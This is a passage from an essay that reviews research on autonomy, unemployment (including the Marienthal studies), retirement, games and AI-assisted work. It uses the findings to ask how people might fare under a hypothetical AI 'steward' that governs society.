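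Nursing home residents with more autonomy also tend to have greater wellness. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, combined 18 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between the two, so differences in one account for about 11% of the differences in the other. Healthier residents can do more for themselves, which may explain part of the link. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomized trials, in which supporting autonomy reduced anxiety and increased physical activity. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* reports that people who felt more in control were less likely to die over twelve years, after adjustment for age and other factors. The researchers believe the link is causal, but a serious illness can also take away people's sense of control long before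 they die.

People in residential care connect small choices with dignity. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* brings together interviews and surveys in which residents wanted to decide what to eat, when to sleep, what to wear and whom to see, and some took this freedom as a sign of respect. These findings are good evidence about self-respect, but they don't show whether residents are free from domination, because a manager who lets them choose their bedtime may still have the power to take that choice away.

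### What happened when the choice ended

In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz tried to separate the effects of having control from those of knowing what is going to happen. He randomly divided 40 people in a retirement home into four groups of ten. Students visited three of the groups for about two months. People in one group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Another group got similar visits and knew the times in advance but couldn't change them. Students visited the third group without warning.

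People who chose when they were visited did better on measures of health, mood and activity than people who had surprise visits or none, but no better than people who only knew the times. With ten people in each group, Schulz could have missed a moderate benefit of control. If control had no such benefit, his result favours Yudkowsky's idea of stable rules, since the steward might help Nerys nearly as much by publishing its flood map as by letting her draw it.

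Schulz went back with Barbara Hanusa two, two and a half, and three and a half years later. In 1978 they reported that the people who had gained from choosing or knowing when students would visit had declined sharply since the visits stopped, while the others had changed little. Missing the students can't fully explain the decline, because the people who had surprise visits lost their students too. Schulz and Hanusa suspected that the residents had credited their improvement to the visits, which ended, whereas Langer and Rodin had encouraged people to credit themselves. Some of the decline may also have been due to chance, since small groups that do unusually well at first tend to do less well later.

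If something similar happened under the steward, the people who remembered having more power would suffer most. Nerys, who once helped look after a river, would suffer more than Ifan, who never did. A survey taken fifty years after the handover might find everyone content, but it would miss most people like Nerys because they would have died.

*Interventions targeting social isolation in older people* (Dickens, Richards and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 32 trials of ways to relieve isolation and loneliness. More than 80% of the schemes in which older people took an active part produced some benefit, compared with 44% of the others. This is encouraging for activities such as choirs, but a scheme counted as beneficial even if it improved only one of the outcomes measured, and the trials had a medium to high risk of bias.

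### Marienthal

Nursing-home residents are usually old and often ill, so we may learn more about people like Nerys from the effects of unemployment. Around 1930 the textile factory that employed most of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, shut down. In 1933 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of the village's 478 families. Their team collected diaries, school essays and records of meals, and timed people walking down the main street.

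The men had more free time than ever and did less with it. They often stopped as they walked down the street, and many couldn't say how they had spent the day. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although borrowing had become free. The women walked faster and stopped less. They still had homes to run on very little money, and the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed.

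The study had no comparison village, and its families were desperately poor, so it can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing wages. The steward guarantees an income, which would spare its residents that poverty. Jahoda later argued that jobs also provide things other than what people take them for. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists five: a shared purpose beyond their own, status and identity, regular contact with people outside the family, something they have to do, and a structure for the day. In her view, people who lose these can't enjoy their leisure and tend to lose heart and self-respect.

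Nerys's choir could supply several of these, because it meets every week and expects her to know her notes, but it would do less to fill the other six days. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* explains Jahoda's view that people who lose their jobs find it hard to make their own timetable because schools and employers have imposed one on them since early childhood. This may be truer of Nerys than of Ifan, who could learn to plan his own days if his school stopped preparing him for an employer.

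EconFIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) argues that a basic income gives people autonomy and safety but doesn't by itself provide meaning, status, social inclusion or a structure for their time. It adds that these needs matter more to some people than to others, and that the long-term unemployed might benefit much more from a guaranteed job.

Economists have tested a job guarantee in Marienthal. UKRI's *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work* describes a scheme that gave jobs paying at least the minimum wage to more than 100 people who had been out of work for a year or longer. Kasy and Lehner compared people who started early with others who had to wait, and with similar people in other towns. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, a report of the same trial, lists gains in income, social status, time structure, social contact and collective purpose, but none in physical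 health. The gains were largely in things that Jahoda thought the village had lost in 1930.

People who were still waiting also reported better well-being, higher status and more inclusion than similar people elsewhere, before they had started work. So some of the benefit seems to come from knowing that they will get a place. But participants' incomes also rose, which again makes it hard to separate the effects of work from those of pay. The scheme also aimed to find people meaningful jobs, and its results don't show how participants would have felt about a job that everybody knew a machine could do better.

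### People who are content without jobs

Many retired people have no job but don't suffer the misery that Jahoda described. Because bad health makes some people retire, Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov (2018) used the ages at which older Americans qualify for pensions to isolate the effect of retirement. They found that retirement improved life satisfaction within a few years and health somewhat later. This method can only measure the effect on people who retire because a pension becomes available, and those people may look forward to retirement more than others do.

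An earlier German study helps explain why pensioners fare better than the unemployed. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed people in a long-running national survey as they reached retirement. Those who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied with their lives, although they had no job before or after. Satisfaction hardly changed among people who retired from jobs. The researchers argue that society expects a man of fifty to work but not a pensioner, so retirement relieves the unemployed of a sense of failure.

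If they are right, part of the harm of unemployment would disappear under the steward, because nobody would expect anyone to have a job. The evidence is weaker for people who never work at all, because the unemployed Germans had spent their lives in a country where most adults worked, and many had earlier careers to look back on.

Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews come closer to being a community without careers. Only a little over half of the men have jobs, and many of the others study religious texts full-time, often for decades. In official surveys, the ultra-Orthodox regularly report greater satisfaction with life than other Israelis. These surveys cover the whole community, including women, most of whom work, so they don't show how satisfied the full-time students are. Members of a close religious group may also feel they ought to say they are satisfied.

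Full-time students have all five of Jahoda's benefits without an employer: a fixed timetable, study partners, demanding work, high status among their neighbours and a shared purpose. Many believe that their study helps to sustain and protect the world, so they don't see the stakes as low. Their example is therefore more useful to a steward's religious residents than to Nerys, who knows that the river will stay in its bed whether or not she sings.

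### Why games satisfy, and how far

Psychologists have a fairly well-developed account of why people enjoy games, based on self-determination theory. According to the theory, everyone needs to feel competent, to act from their own choice and to be close to other people. In 2006 Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski tested it in three studies of students who played console games and a survey of 730 people who played online role-playing games. Players who felt more competent and freer enjoyed their games more, as did online players who felt closer to other players. People can meet all three needs in a game without affecting anything outside it, but the studies measured mood over a session, not satisfaction with years of play.

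In *Mastering uncertainty*, Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022) point out a gap in the theory. If people simply enjoyed doing well, they would choose games they were sure to win. They propose that people enjoy doing better than they expected, which happens most often while they are still learning. This would explain the appeal of both very hard games, whose players fail repeatedly, and "idle" games, which present no apparent challenge but keep delivering progress. Their argument is theoretical, but if it is right, Yudkowsky's players staring at a screen that read "YOU WIN" would soon be bored, and residents of a world of games would need a steady supply of games they hadn't mastered.

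Playing video games more doesn't seem to make people happier. In 2022 Matti Vuorre and colleagues combined well-being surveys from 38,935 players with publishers' records of how long each had played one of seven games. Over six weeks, playing more had little or no effect on well-being. Well-being was higher among people who played because they wanted to than among those who felt they had to. The records are much more reliable than players' memories. But everyone in the sample already played and had volunteered for the study, and people harmed by a game might have quit before it began.

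Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues (2024) were better able to identify cause and effect because they studied lotteries. Games consoles were scarce in Japan during the pandemic, so shops drew lots to decide who could buy one. Winning a lottery and getting a console improved people's mental well-being, though the benefit shrank among those who played for more than about three hours a day. So games can do some good, but this is poor evidence that people could live well on games alone, especially because they had fewer other things to do in the pandemic.

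### Working with an AI

Experiments on AI at work come closest to testing how a steward's help might affect people's motivation. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants. Some participants used an AI for a task such as drafting an email or a performance review, then did a different task alone. The AI improved their work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. When they switched to working alone, their sense of control rose, but their motivation fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%.

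These results may not apply to activities like choirs. The participants were paid to do short office tasks, such as writing performance reviews, which few people do for enjoyment, and the experiments couldn't show whether the boredom lasted beyond the session. If the effect did carry over, Nerys might let the steward help her write the concert programme and then find it dull to write a verse for Ifan's birthday by herself. Keeping the steward out of a reserved domain might not protect her interest in it if she got used to the steward's help everywhere else.

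In an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Those who used ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their essays, and most of them couldn't accurately quote a line from what they had just written. The essays were on set topics with a time limit, so participants had good reason to let the AI do the writing. People who had chosen their own subjects might have done more of it themselves.

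### The society outside

All of these people lived in societies that humans still ran, so they could leave large matters to others without thinking that humans had lost control of them. Langer and Rodin's residents could vote, and their relatives could complain to the state about the home. Pensioners can vote against a government that cuts their pensions. Israel's full-time students rely on other people's taxes, donations and wages, but their parties have often been part of the government.

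It is therefore hard to know how much of their contentment would survive under the steward. A nursing-home resident may be happy to choose only her plant partly because her daughter is out in the world deciding other things. Nerys couldn't think of Ifan as deciding such things. The Swiss studies of direct democracy have the same limitation.

People under dictatorships have had almost no political power, but most dictators treated them so badly that it is hard to separate the effects of powerlessness from those of mistreatment. They could also look forward to the dictator's death, while Nerys has no comparable event to wait for. Franco ruled Spain for nearly forty years, and Spaniards voted for a democratic constitution a little over three years after he died in 1975.
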